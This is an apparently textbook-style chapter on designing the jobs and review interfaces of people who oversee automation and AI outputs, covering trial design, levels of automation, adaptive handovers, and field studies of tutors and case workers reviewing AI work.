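Suppose an agency wants to redesign the job of the 48 case workers who approve its AI-written benefit letters. Each reviews 60 drafts a day. For the first eight weeks, everyone does the existing job. The agency then randomly assigns 24 people to the redesigned job for another eight weeks, while the other 24 continue as before as a comparison group. If the redesign works, the comparison group can move to the new job afterwards.

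The comparison group matters because a new law or a busy season could affect everyone's performance. If colleagues sit together and share tips, the agency should assign whole teams instead of individuals, which will require more people. The agency should also keep the same version of the AI throughout. If an update is unavoidable, both groups should get it on the same day.

With one planted error in every 100 drafts, each case worker sees about 24 in eight weeks, and each group sees 576. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, those 576 provide about as much information as 268 independent items, which is just enough to detect a difference between 75% and 85%. Comparing each person with their own first eight weeks should make the estimate more precise.

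The trial also needs to measure how many real errors case workers miss, because planted errors may be easier to spot or unlike real ones. If the AI makes errors in 1% of its drafts, each group will encounter about 576 real errors in eight weeks. If case workers catch 75% of them, 144 will remain among more than 57,000 approved letters. Experts who reread a random sample of 4,000 approved letters would find only about 10 errors, and chance alone could make that number anything from 5 to 18. Rereading is therefore a rough check on the results from planted errors, and successful appeals from claimants can supplement it.

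Planting a fault in a running plant or a moving car could be dangerous, so operators who monitor live systems can be tested in a simulator instead. They supervise it for as long as a normal quiet shift, and at an unpredictable time it replays a failure that the real system once had. The designer records whether the operator notices, when they act and whether they do the right thing. Each session includes only one or two failures, so the designer needs many operators to detect anything smaller than a large difference.

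Case workers in both groups complete the motivation questionnaire in the second, fifth and eighth weeks of each period. The later results matter most, because people can enjoy a new way of working at first for its novelty. In the same weeks, a few volunteers answer thought probes in sessions that contain no planted errors.

The agency should decide in advance what would count as success. It might require detection to rise by 10 percentage points without more wrongful rejections or people seeing less value in the work. If detection rises but people report much more pressure and see less value in the work, they may be working harder only because they feel watched, and the agency should extend the trial before adopting the new job. If motivation improves and detection stays the same, the new job may still be worth adopting for the case workers' sake, but the agency can't claim that it made oversight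 more effective.

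## Dividing the work between person and machine

Before improving a supervisory job, a designer should ask whether anyone ought to be doing it. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, considered this for cars that steer and control their own speed while a driver watches the road. They grouped the possible remedies into six solution areas:

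1. Avoid the role. Either the person drives, or the car drives without needing anyone to watch.
2. Reduce the role. The automation runs for shorter periods or does less.
3. Change how the role feels. The person keeps acting, while the machine shares the controls or helps in the background.
4. Shape the person's behaviour through training, selection, rewards or game-like features.
5. Support the person's thinking with displays that explain what the automation is doing and what it will do next.
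6. Use the surroundings. For example, a cruise control display can show how the gap to the car ahead compares with what the system can handle.

Three raters then sorted 34 publications on supervisory control into these areas. Supporting people's thinking, reducing the role and using the surroundings were the most common recommendations, and avoiding the role was the least common. This ranking is weak evidence of what works. The literature search was for ways to keep people attentive during supervision, so it would have missed most arguments against having them supervise. The raters also all agreed on the best category for only six publications.

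### Full automation, less automation or a different role

Full automation makes most sense when the machine can reach a safe state without help and a person could not correct it in time. It also spares people from supervising the machine, which they do badly. Cabrall and colleagues describe a study in which drivers using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads showed signs of complacency and trusted the car too much. The researchers concluded that a person should either drive or have no part in driving. Ford and Waymo had also decided to skip cars that need constant supervision.

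Automated systems still need people because situations still arise that the designers did not foresee. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, gives this as one reason why nuclear plants still need operators. Operators also take over when automation fails, do work for which no suitable sensors exist, and make decisions whose consequences call for human judgement. These are reasons to have a capable person available, but they don't require that person to watch a screen all day.

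With less automation, the person does the task and the machine acts as a backup. The person keeps their skills and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and the work stays more interesting. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off at Tempe, works this way. In one simulator study that Cabrall and colleagues cite, drivers kept their lane better and found the system more acceptable when the automation was a backup than when it drove and handed control back to them. In another, drivers steered more steadily when the steering wheel nudged them towards the right path. But people still make mistakes and do work that a machine could do, which may be too expensive for a job like drafting thousands of letters a day.

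Designers can give a supervisor a few decisions to make instead of constant watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this for AI agents, because nobody can approve every step of a long task. People would make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and hard to reverse an action is. For example, a developer might approve a coding agent's plan and any deletion of customer data, but not each command that reads a file.

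The *Consensus* also proposes relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This saves effort, but unless the remaining approvals cover the riskiest actions, they will contain fewer errors, and people will have less reason to check them. People should therefore have something to do in the remaining decisions besides catching errors, such as choosing between two reasonable plans.

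### Levels of automation and the trade-off

Most systems fall between manual work and full automation. Engineers often divide a task into four stages. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) illustrates these with air traffic control. Controllers gather information about each aircraft, combine it, decide on speeds, headings and altitudes, and get pilots to carry out those decisions. A machine can do more or less at each stage. At the decision stage, it might list options, recommend one, act unless someone vetoes it, or act alone. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes over a later one.

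In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how the level of automation affects recovery from a failure. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision, and then had it fail. Cabrall and colleagues report that people responded more slowly just after the failure than under manual control, and that the delay was worse after full automation than after partial automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the delay to a shift from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also treats intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

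Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea more broadly in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, they ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
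| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and make recovery worse. The trade-off looked steepest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions, with taus of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters. But only two of the six experiments that covered this change measured recovery from a complete breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a general rule.

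An experiment with a simulated weapons system also supports leaving the decision to the person. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to fire than when the computer did everything.

A designer can compare two levels by adding their routine costs to the expected cost of failures. As an illustration, suppose that routine errors cost 40 units per 1,000 hours with high automation and 60 with partial automation. When the automation fails, operators fail to recover 50% of the time with high automation and 20% with partial automation, and each failed recovery costs 500 units. If the automation fails f times per 1,000 hours, the totals are

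high automation: 40 + 0.5 × 500 × f = 40 + 250f

partial automation: 60 + 0.2 × 500 × f = 60 + 100f

The totals are equal when f is about 0.13, or one failure every 7,500 hours. If failures are rarer than that, high automation has the lower total, even though people handle failures worse under it. If a failed recovery adds 50,000 units instead of 500, the threshold becomes one failure every 750,000 hours. Worse recovery is not always a reason to automate less, but it matters a great deal where one failure could be a disaster.

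### Does the trade-off apply to experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that designers can learn much about complex workplaces from these results. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Of those four, more automation improved routine performance in one, made it worse in another and had no clear effect in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite their own simulator study of licensed nuclear operators, in which more automation did not change routine performance but improved the operators' awareness.

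The objection weakens the case for a universal trade-off but does not show that experts are immune to it. Only one of the four experiments, which studied air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown. It found no effect, but a single small experiment can easily miss one.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels of automation are useful to engineers. Several airlines dropped policies based on fixed levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't form a single scale. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies to similar criticism from another researcher by arguing that simplifying the trade-off model or adding detail to it can make it more useful for design. Until someone tests more experts, designers can use the model to suggest which failures to rehearse in a simulator, but not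 to choose a level.

What people do with their spare attention also matters. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers' awareness deteriorated compared with manual driving when they took up other tasks. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that findings on workload in partly automated driving are mixed. Some studies found unsuitable levels, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

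Automation can also be unsafe when it leaves the decision to a person. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which people used AI predictions to judge whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell sharply when the AI was most wrong, even when the data shown alongside the prediction did not support it. The same researchers' article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, points out that good average performance can hide rare but severe failures.

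### Choosing from a shortlist

Designers can also limit a person's choices without taking over the decision entirely. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), the drone experiment mentioned earlier, tested how far such limits can go, using data from 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Towards the end of each, a sound signalled a problem such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose.

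The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that the researchers could ask everyone about responsibility.

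Participants who could select only one action saved the drone more often and decided faster than those who could choose from two, four or six. The experiment's design largely guaranteed this result, because the single available action was always correct. Accuracy did not differ reliably among the other three groups.

Having only one action also made the work less satisfying in some ways. Participants with one action felt less autonomy than every other group and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six actions. These differences grew over time. Between the first and ninth videos, the gap in autonomy between the groups with one and six actions rose from 0.45 to 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, and the gap in meaningfulness rose from 0.31 to 0.71.

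Motivation ratings did not differ between the groups, but the researchers measured motivation with only one statement about enjoyment, "I have fun performing the task". The ratings of meaningfulness come closer to measuring identified regulation, which is the more realistic target for supervisory work. Participants also used the system for only about ten minutes, which may have been too short for a loss of meaning to affect their enjoyment.

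Among participants with at least two actions, those who felt more autonomy were more accurate. Accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point on the autonomy scale, after accounting for the number of actions and how far the participant had got. Participants who were more motivated or found the task more meaningful took slightly longer to decide but were no more accurate.

The link between autonomy and accuracy doesn't show that feeling autonomous makes people choose better. The researchers could randomly assign the number of actions, but not how much autonomy each person felt within a group. Participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more in control. One of the two autonomy statements was about being able to decide independently how to prevent crashes, and someone who had just prevented one would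 be more likely to agree with it. People who understood the task better may also have felt more autonomy and made fewer mistakes.

*AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same 274 participants, reports the same main results and adds more theory about job design. It still presents the relationship between autonomy and accuracy as an association. To test for a causal effect, researchers could give two groups the same useful options but explain to only one group why the AI had removed the other options. If the explanation raised both autonomy and accuracy, that would strengthen the case for a causal link, although the explanation might also improve accuracy by teaching people about the task.

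The results suggest that an AI can remove poor options without making people feel powerless, as long as a real choice remains. But the AI may also remove the right option. If the only action left is right 80% of the time, even a fully attentive operator can't save more than 80% of the drones. An interface could let operators restore a removed option when they have evidence that the AI is wrong.

*Don't blame me* warns that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which make people feel in charge without letting them affect the outcome. For example, participants could reject every action, but this could not save the drone, and they chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions. Accuracy improved only when participants had no meaningful choice left, and the paper asks whether the law should require human oversight at all in such cases.

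People who lose their influence may also find harmful ways to regain it. *Give Me a Choice* cites a case study of loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and passing on its decisions. They began to manipulate the data to change the results.

### How adaptive automation works

The division of work can also change while the system is running. Adaptive automation hands work to the person or takes it back as conditions or the person's state change, and each cycle has three steps.

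The trigger determines when the division of work changes. It may be an event (such as the start of an aircraft's descent), a drop in the operator's performance, or a physical sign of low alertness. An event is simple to detect but doesn't show how alert the operator is. By the time performance drops, the operator may already have missed something, and supervisors often do too little for anyone to measure their performance. Physical signs can be measured continuously, but one such measure, an EEG engagement index, also responds to workload.

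At the handover, the operator receives a specific task and the information needed to do it. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems work better when they follow etiquette like a human crew's. For instance, a colleague would not normally hand someone a new task during a critical step. The designer also has to decide what happens if the operator does not accept the task. The machine could keep doing it or bring the system to a safe state.

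The task returns to the machine after a set time or once the operator has recovered. If this happens too soon, the task may switch repeatedly between person and machine. Cabrall and colleagues describe an experiment in which automation switched on and off every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People did better at the task with shorter cycles, but only by working harder and giving it priority over their other tasks. The researchers concluded that very short cycles disrupt work when people have several things to do.

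### Evidence from temporary handovers

In a well-known 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, which Cabrall and colleagues summarise, participants who temporarily took back control of an automated task later monitored the automation better than people whose task had stayed automated throughout. A short period of manual work can therefore be useful even if the machine then takes over again. It may remind people how the system behaves or break the monotony.

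Performance may depend more on which parts of the work people do manually than on how much they do. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports an experiment in which 30 people controlled a simulation at five levels of automation while watching a gauge. The researchers also varied the share of time under automation from none to all. That share had little effect on performance or awareness compared with the level of automation, but it was the main influence on workload and on how well people watched the gauge. A designer might therefore first choose which tasks to automate, then adjust how often to automate them to keep the workload manageable.

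Di Flumeri and colleagues tested a trigger for lowering automation, based on brain activity, with 14 professional air traffic controllers from Italy. The controllers monitored simulated arrivals and departures and stepped in when there was a conflict or emergency. Automation stayed high throughout one scenario. In the other, it dropped when EEG and eye tracking indicated low vigilance, and the controllers had to do more themselves, such as formally accepting each aircraft into their airspace.

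Vigilance fell during long periods of high automation, and the adaptive system kept the controllers more involved. The brain and eye measurements, the controllers' performance and their own ratings all supported this. The evidence is encouraging and comes from experts doing realistic work, but the experiment had no group whose automation dropped on a fixed schedule. The benefit may have come from having more to do, whether or not the EEG triggered the change at the right moment. A timer would be cheaper and wouldn't require operators to let their employer record their brain activity.

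In their wider review, O'Hara and Higgins similarly found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand the automation. It also helped operators notice and recover from failures, though the research on this was limited.

### When handovers go wrong

A system that reacts to inattention may give control to someone who isn't ready for it. In a driving simulator study that Cabrall and colleagues describe, one version of an automated car returned control at fixed intervals, and another returned it when drivers had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the predictable handovers. A driver who is looking away has to find out what is happening before acting, which can take seconds, much longer than traffic may allow.

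Handing over a task can therefore be a good way to re-engage an inattentive operator if the task is safe, but not if it is urgent. For example, an air traffic controller who has lost focus could start by accepting an aircraft that is still far away. If handovers follow a fixed schedule, operators may stop paying attention until their next turn. Varying the interval between handovers and announcing each one a minute in advance might give people time to prepare without letting them relax completely.

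People also need to know who is in charge of what. The Eastern Airlines crew described earlier did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and adaptive automation creates more changes that people can miss. A label such as "level 2" is not much help if a machine can control speed, altitude and communication separately. Listing who has each task and making the operator confirm every change is clearer. Jamieson and Skraaning note that a control-room crew must also decide whether one person deals with the automation or everyone does. If nobody settles this in advance, two operators may each assume the other has accepted the handover.

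Returned work can also feel pointless when operators know that the machine could do it just as well. They may see it as a test of their obedience. In self-determination theory, this would be external regulation, and they might do only enough to satisfy the system. Cabrall and colleagues discuss a proposal to make automation appear less capable than it is so that people pay more attention, but they acknowledge that such deception may be unethical. Operators who discovered it would also have a reason to doubt genuine warnings.

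Genuine reasons for returning work to people include keeping up a skill they will need in an emergency, making a judgement the machine makes badly, and learning enough about a case to review others like it. Managers should say which reason applies and check that it is true.

For example, suppose the case worker who approves 60 benefit letters a day spends six minutes on each. The agency could give her two whole claims a day to investigate and answer herself. If each claim took 45 minutes, she would still have time for 45 approvals. She would regain some variety and see a few cases through from start to finish. The agency would finish 13 fewer letters a day, so it should run a trial to find out whether she catches more errors in the 45 she still approves.

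## Designing the operator's interface for choice, feedback and purpose

Designers who can't change an operator's tasks can often still change the interface. The interface affects which cases operators see first, which actions they can take and whether they learn the results of their corrections. It therefore affects how well the job meets their basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness.

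### Principles based on the three needs

Engineers have often assumed that operators arrive motivated, or that motivating them is a manager's job. Self-determination theory implies that the technology matters too, and human factors researchers have drawn five design principles from it:

1. Make the system work well. People can't feel competent with a clumsy interface, though ease of use alone won't motivate them.
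2. Support all three needs. Operators should have as much choice of goals and methods as is safe, demands that match their skills, and contact with other people.
3. Connect the task to what operators already value. A case worker who joined a benefits agency to help families should be able to see which family a letter concerns.
4. Treat need satisfaction as a result to measure, alongside speed and errors.
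5. Change the organisation as well as the screen. A good interface may improve an afternoon's work, but the effect won't last if the rest of the job works against it.

The same information can support an operator's psychological needs or undermine them. Telling an operator "You missed three wrong rent figures this month, all in shared tenancies" helps them improve, while using the same data to tell them "You are below the team target" puts pressure on them. Too much choice can also be a problem, because an operator with 15 ways to sort a queue may spend more effort on sorting than on reading.

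Much of the early evidence for applying the theory to technology came from video games and software for managing diabetes. Unlike players, operators can't stop when they get bored, and unlike patients looking after their own health, they usually protect someone else. The principles are a reasonable starting point, but they still need testing in supervisory work.

### Introducing a dull task

One experiment comes closer to monitoring. Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, had people watch a screen for a small dot of light that appeared now and then in random places. The researchers varied three parts of the instructions:

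- whether they gave a meaningful reason for doing the task;
- whether they admitted that people might find it boring;
- whether their wording conveyed choice or relied on words such as "should" and "must".

Participants were then free to do as they liked for a while. The researchers recorded how long they kept working at the task, and asked how useful and interesting they found it and how much choice they had felt. Giving a reason for the task, admitting that it was boring and avoiding controlling language all helped people take it on willingly. When the instructions gave little of this support, people who took on the goal tended to do so through introjection, which is motivation by guilt and pride.

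The study reported no performance data, so we don't know whether the willing participants spotted more dots. It supports a claim about motivation, and the earlier evidence suggests any gain in detection would be modest.

People who work out of guilt can be hard to tell from people who work willingly. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) describes a study of schoolchildren in which both introjected motivation (working to avoid guilt) and identified motivation (working because one values the task) were associated with trying hard, and parents saw both as signs of a motivated child. But introjected motivation was also associated with anxiety and poor coping after failure. If adults are similar, an operator who monitors a system out of guilt may look as diligent as a colleague who believes in the work, but cope much worse when an error gets through.

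A designer can apply the experiment to the message at the start of a review session. Many systems would display something like "You must review all drafts. The system records incomplete reviews." An alternative would be:

"Please check the income figure in each draft. The AI sometimes counts one payslip twice, and nobody else reads the letter before it goes out. Most drafts will be fine, so this can get tedious. Take them in any order you like."

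Every part of the message has to be true, including the claim that nobody else reads the letters. The message should appear once per session, or when the reason changes, because few people will read the same paragraph 60 times a day.

### The SMART model and twelve considerations

The three needs describe what people require from work but not which features of a job provide it. Parker and Knight's *The SMART model of work design* (2024) fills this gap by sorting the features of good work into five groups:

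- Stimulating work has variety, draws on several skills, and requires people to process information and solve problems.
- Mastery comes from a clear role and from feedback, both from the work itself and from other people.
- Autonomous work lets people make decisions and choose their methods and timing.
- Relational work offers support from colleagues, matters to other people and brings contact with those who benefit.
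- Tolerable work does not overload people, make contradictory demands or intrude on their home life.

Faas and colleagues combined this model with what they learned from the AI grading exercise described at the start. That exercise was part of four co-design workshops, in which prospective users help to design a product. Each group of three met twice for two hours. In the first session they checked the AI's grades and worked out what support they needed, and in the second they built a paper mock-up of a better screen. The researchers drew up twelve considerations and illustrated each with an element from the workshops.

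| Feature | Consideration | Interface element |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | A mix of exercises, answer lengths and kinds of mistake |
| | Meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases, so that no student fails unfairly |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
| | Understanding one's role | A "change grading" button but no "accept" button |
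| | Feedback | Grade statistics that show the effect of a correction at once |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing | A place to save tests and return to them later |
| | Choice of method | Sorting and grouping, so that operators decide what to check |
| Relational | Contact with peers | A way to share interesting answers |
| | Contact with people affected | Space for encouraging or helpful comments to students |
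| | Relationship with the AI | A human-like AI that discusses its decisions |
| Tolerable | Manageable load | Figures for each exercise that help operators plan their effort |
| | Clear division of tasks | Corrections only by asking the AI to grade again |

Faas and colleagues don't present these as rules, because improving one feature can worsen another. A count of unchecked tests gives operators feedback but may also make them feel they ought to check every test. All four groups drew progress bars, but one then removed its bar and two others tied theirs to small, achievable goals. The human-like AI might make the work less lonely but bias the operator's judgement.

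Nobody built the mock-ups or tested whether they helped people find errors, so the considerations are most useful as a checklist for noticing what a design has left out.

### Why the graders went back to grading

The missing "accept" button was a response to a problem in all four groups. Participants knew their job was to oversee the AI, yet most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. One psychologist said the layout brought back old habits because it looked like the exams they had graded before. Others felt so responsible for every mark that they would have finished the work in their free time.

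Two groups left out an "accept" button beside each test because it suggests that each test needs a decision. They used a single button to finish the whole task instead. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them, so that operators who found a wrong mark would not go back to grading. Some groups added reminders to take a break or to stop after a set time.

This solution has a drawback that the workshops did not explore. Without an "accept" button, a test that the operator checked and left unchanged looks the same as one they never opened. The AI's marks also stand by default, so the job becomes more like monitoring than step-by-step approval. That may suit grading, where checking a sample can be enough, but it wouldn't suit decisions that the law requires a person to make. In either case, the software should record which items the operator opened.

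Letting operators make corrections only by asking the AI is riskier. It keeps the roles clear, but an operator who knows the right mark may have to ask repeatedly while the AI keeps getting it wrong. The drone experiment also showed that people find work less meaningful when they have no real choice left. A designer could put direct corrections on a separate screen, which keeps them available without encouraging the operator to regrade everything.

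Which errors people looked for also affected how they felt. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks, because that seemed the most efficient way to find points the AI should not have awarded, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI had failed by mistake, and had a better experience. Highlighting only harsh grading would make the task more satisfying, but operators would miss errors in the students' favour. The screen could show both kinds of error and explain that the purpose is to make the marks fair.

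### Six changes in a three-month field study

Two short sessions can't show whether such features help people who do the work every week. Faas and colleagues' later study provides some evidence. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations as part of their normal job. The assistant served 159 students.

The researchers used action research, which means studying a problem with the people who have it, making a change and observing the effect. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The tutors also completed four questionnaires and attended workshops after six and twelve weeks. None of the researchers belonged to the team that ran the course, which should have made it easier for tutors to complain.

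By the first workshop, the tutors found the task repetitive and their goal unclear, and didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. Several felt disconnected from the students. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students, not to look after an AI. The tutors had few complaints about their freedom or the amount of work. In the weekly meetings, they brought up the oversight task less often as the semester went on.

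In week nine, the researchers introduced five new interface features and changed the assistant's behaviour.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length | Valued the control and could focus on interesting cases, but still found the work repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and a comment for the other tutors | Valued the sense of community and wanted to include students |
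| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Welcomed it, but wanted comments sooner and more often |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Discussed it little; one used it to take hard cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who stayed anonymous and could not reply | Felt little connection with students, but could respond to specific mistakes |
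| Change to the AI | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | Saw that feedback could matter, but doubted that it usually did |

The filter and peer sharing were the clearest successes. The researchers would keep both, provide comments and updates to the AI more often, and drop the other two features. The tutors suggested other ways to reduce repetition, such as giving one piece of feedback on a group of similar conversations, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when a written comment would add nothing.

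Some of the most useful evidence came from tutors' workarounds. One tutor used student messaging to give the AI feedback on particular messages, because the review form covered only the conversation as a whole. Tutors had also been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels before the sharing feature existed. Because workarounds take effort, they are stronger evidence that people want a feature than a polite answer to a question about it.

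The filter can weaken oversight. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. Eight tutors who each reviewed the minimum of five a week would cover about 480 in twelve weeks, or roughly a fifth. If they all prefer long, unusual conversations, nobody will notice the assistant's mistakes in short, ordinary ones. One solution is to let tutors choose three of their five conversations and have the software pick the other two at random.

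### Where the interviews and ratings disagree

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated mastery higher, and the other's rating stayed the same. Yet in the final workshop all eight were still unsure what effect their feedback had. The questionnaire's wording may explain the mismatch. Its three mastery statements covered information about one's performance, feedback from the team and clear goals, but not whether a tutor's reviews changed the AI. The new inbox provided feedback from the team, so agreement with that statement should have risen almost automatically.

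Ratings for relational work mostly stayed flat or fell, even though tutors praised peer sharing. The wording may again be part of the reason, because the two relational statements are about affecting other people's lives and getting to know others. Tutors who already met every week could enjoy sharing odd conversations without agreeing more with either statement.

Tolerability ratings fell somewhat, although tutors said little about workload in the final workshop and one found that saving conversations helped. The tutors were also students, so end-of-semester pressure from their own courses may have affected their answers. Stimulation ratings varied more than before, which suggests that the changes helped some tutors more than others.

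The rise in mastery ratings may well be real, but it would not be very surprising if it were due to chance. The researchers did not run statistical tests on the eight people's ratings, so this judgment rests on a rough calculation. If each changed rating were equally likely to rise or fall, all seven would move in the same direction about once in 64 times. Since the questionnaire covered five features of work, the chance of seeing such a pattern in at least one of them would be roughly 8%.

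Even if the rise was real, the study can't show which of the six changes caused it, because they were all introduced together and no other group kept the old interface. The tutors also used the new version for only about three weeks, while it was still a novelty. The evidence for the problems is much stronger, because tutors raised repetition and doubt about their impact in both workshops, six weeks apart, and the doubt remained after an attempt to fix it. Designers have good reason to look for those problems in similar review jobs, and some promising features to try, but no estimate of how much any feature would help.

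### What an interface cannot supply

Two of the tutors' problems lay outside the interface. One was that they had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. Suppose a student is stuck on a probability exercise. One tutor thinks the assistant should give a small hint so that the student does the thinking, while another thinks it should work through the first step. More information about the AI would not settle this, because the tutors disagree about what a good answer is.

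An interface can display a standard, show tutors where their judgements differ and give them a place to discuss the differences, but someone with authority still has to choose the standard. Even if five tutors want shorter hints and three want longer ones, that person must decide whether to follow the majority or protect the students who need more help. If nobody decides, whichever tutor opens the conversation makes the choice.

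A designer can check for a missing standard by giving two operators the same outputs, but overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers check the same 200 drafts. Both correct the same four, and each corrects another four that the other approves. They agree on 192 of the 200 drafts, or 96%, mainly because most drafts are fine. But they agree on only four of the 12 drafts that at least one of them corrects, or 33%, so they are often applying different standards for what counts as an error.

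The other problem was that the tutors' feedback had little effect. The lecturer wanted to find out how good it was before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it to change the assistant only once, mainly by instructing it to give shorter explanations and hints that gave less away. This caution protected the students, but for most of the semester an interface would have had no effect to show. The tutors lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and their doubts were justified.

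It would be better to tell tutors who will read their comments and when the team will next revise the assistant than to show a message such as "Your feedback makes the assistant better." If no one uses the feedback, that message gives tutors a false sense of influence. Self-determination theory predicts that such attempts at manipulation will produce guilt or compliance at best. If the team has no plans to read the comments or revise the assistant, it should reconsider whether to ask for reviews at all.

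### Privacy and independent judgement

Features that bring operators closer to the people affected can also expose those people. Students knew that tutors would review their conversations, and the interface did not show their names. But a student who mentions an illness or a failed exam may still be recognisable, and sharing the conversation lets every tutor read it. Messages from tutors add to the exposure, because they start a relationship that the student did not ask for, based on an anonymous conversation.

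The tutors' private channels show that leaving these features out does not necessarily protect privacy. A sharing page inside the system lets the organisation control who sees a conversation and when it is deleted. Tutors could share only the relevant passage, and the software could flag names, dates and health details before they post it. Students could also choose whether to accept messages. Some tutors would then have less contact than they wanted, but their need for connection does not outweigh a student's wish to be left alone.

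Some tutors valued the task because it taught them how the assistant answered students and helped them reflect on their own teaching. This was one of the few rewards that did not depend on seeing their feedback take effect, so designers might want to build on it. But Faas and colleagues warn that learning from the AI could weaken tutors' ability to judge it independently. For example, a tutor who has adopted the assistant's explanation of confidence intervals may not notice that it is slightly wrong.

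Operators can still learn from the work if the material comes from a source other than the assistant. The review screen could link to the lecturer's explanation from the course, and a tutor could compare the assistant's answer with it. Peer sharing also needs care, because if tutors see a colleague's verdict first, eight reviewers may repeat one person's opinion. The software can hide other people's comments until the tutor has recorded a judgement.

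### Redesigning a review screen

These ideas can be tested on the screen used by the case worker who approves AI-written benefit letters. Suppose it shows one draft at a time in a fixed order, with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons and a counter that reads "37 of 60". The agency requires a person to approve each letter, so the designer cannot leave out the "Approve" button the way the graders did, but can still make the following changes.

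| Change to the screen | What it serves | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| A line above each draft states what the letter does, such as "Stops housing payments from 1 June" | Purpose and relatedness | She reports more pressure or guilt but sees no more value in the work |
| She chooses the order of 40 drafts by type of claim, and the software picks the other 20 at random | Autonomy and variety | She catches fewer planted errors in the random drafts, or leaves all the hard claims until the end of the day |
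| "Correct" and "Ask a colleague" join "Approve" and "Reject" | Autonomy and competence | Most corrections concern style, or a few people receive everyone's hard cases |
| A panel shows the agency's definition of a serious error, with two examples | Competence | Colleagues who check the same drafts still disagree about which ones need correcting |
| A weekly list shows what happened to her corrections | Competence and purpose | Most entries still read "under consideration" after a month |
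| She can share a passage without personal details, and sees colleagues' views after recording her own | Relatedness | People keep using private chats, or personal details appear in shared passages |
| Short blocks of ten drafts replace the counter | A tolerable workload | She rushes the last few drafts in each block |

The line about the letter's effect should state the consequence factually. "Stops housing payments from 1 June" gives her a reason to check the facts. "A family could lose its home if you get this wrong" may be equally true, but it relies on fear, and she would read some version of it many times a day. The line should also come from the claim record, not the AI's draft, because an error in the draft could otherwise appear in both places and seem to be confirmed.

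An entry in the weekly list might read: "You corrected the rent in a letter on 12 May. The AI had missed the second page of the lease. The technical team fixed this on 20 May." From this she learns that she was right, why the error happened and what changed as a result. The list should also include corrections that turned out to be wrong, because she can't improve if she sees only her successes.

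The designer should introduce these changes in two stages. The definition of a serious error and the weekly list come first, because more choice does little for someone who doesn't know what to look for or whether it matters. The agency can then add the choice of drafts, the new buttons and the sharing feature, and see whether they improve the results further. Each stage needs a comparison group, for the same reasons as in the trial described earlier.

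The weekly list will take more staff time than any other part of the redesign. If 48 case workers each correct two drafts a week, tracing all 96 corrections at ten minutes each will take 16 hours. The agency could instead trace a random quarter of them in four hours and explain that it traced only a sample. If it can't spare four hours, it should leave the list out, because a page of unanswered corrections would only confirm the case workers' suspicions.

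## Choosing when and how the AI offers help

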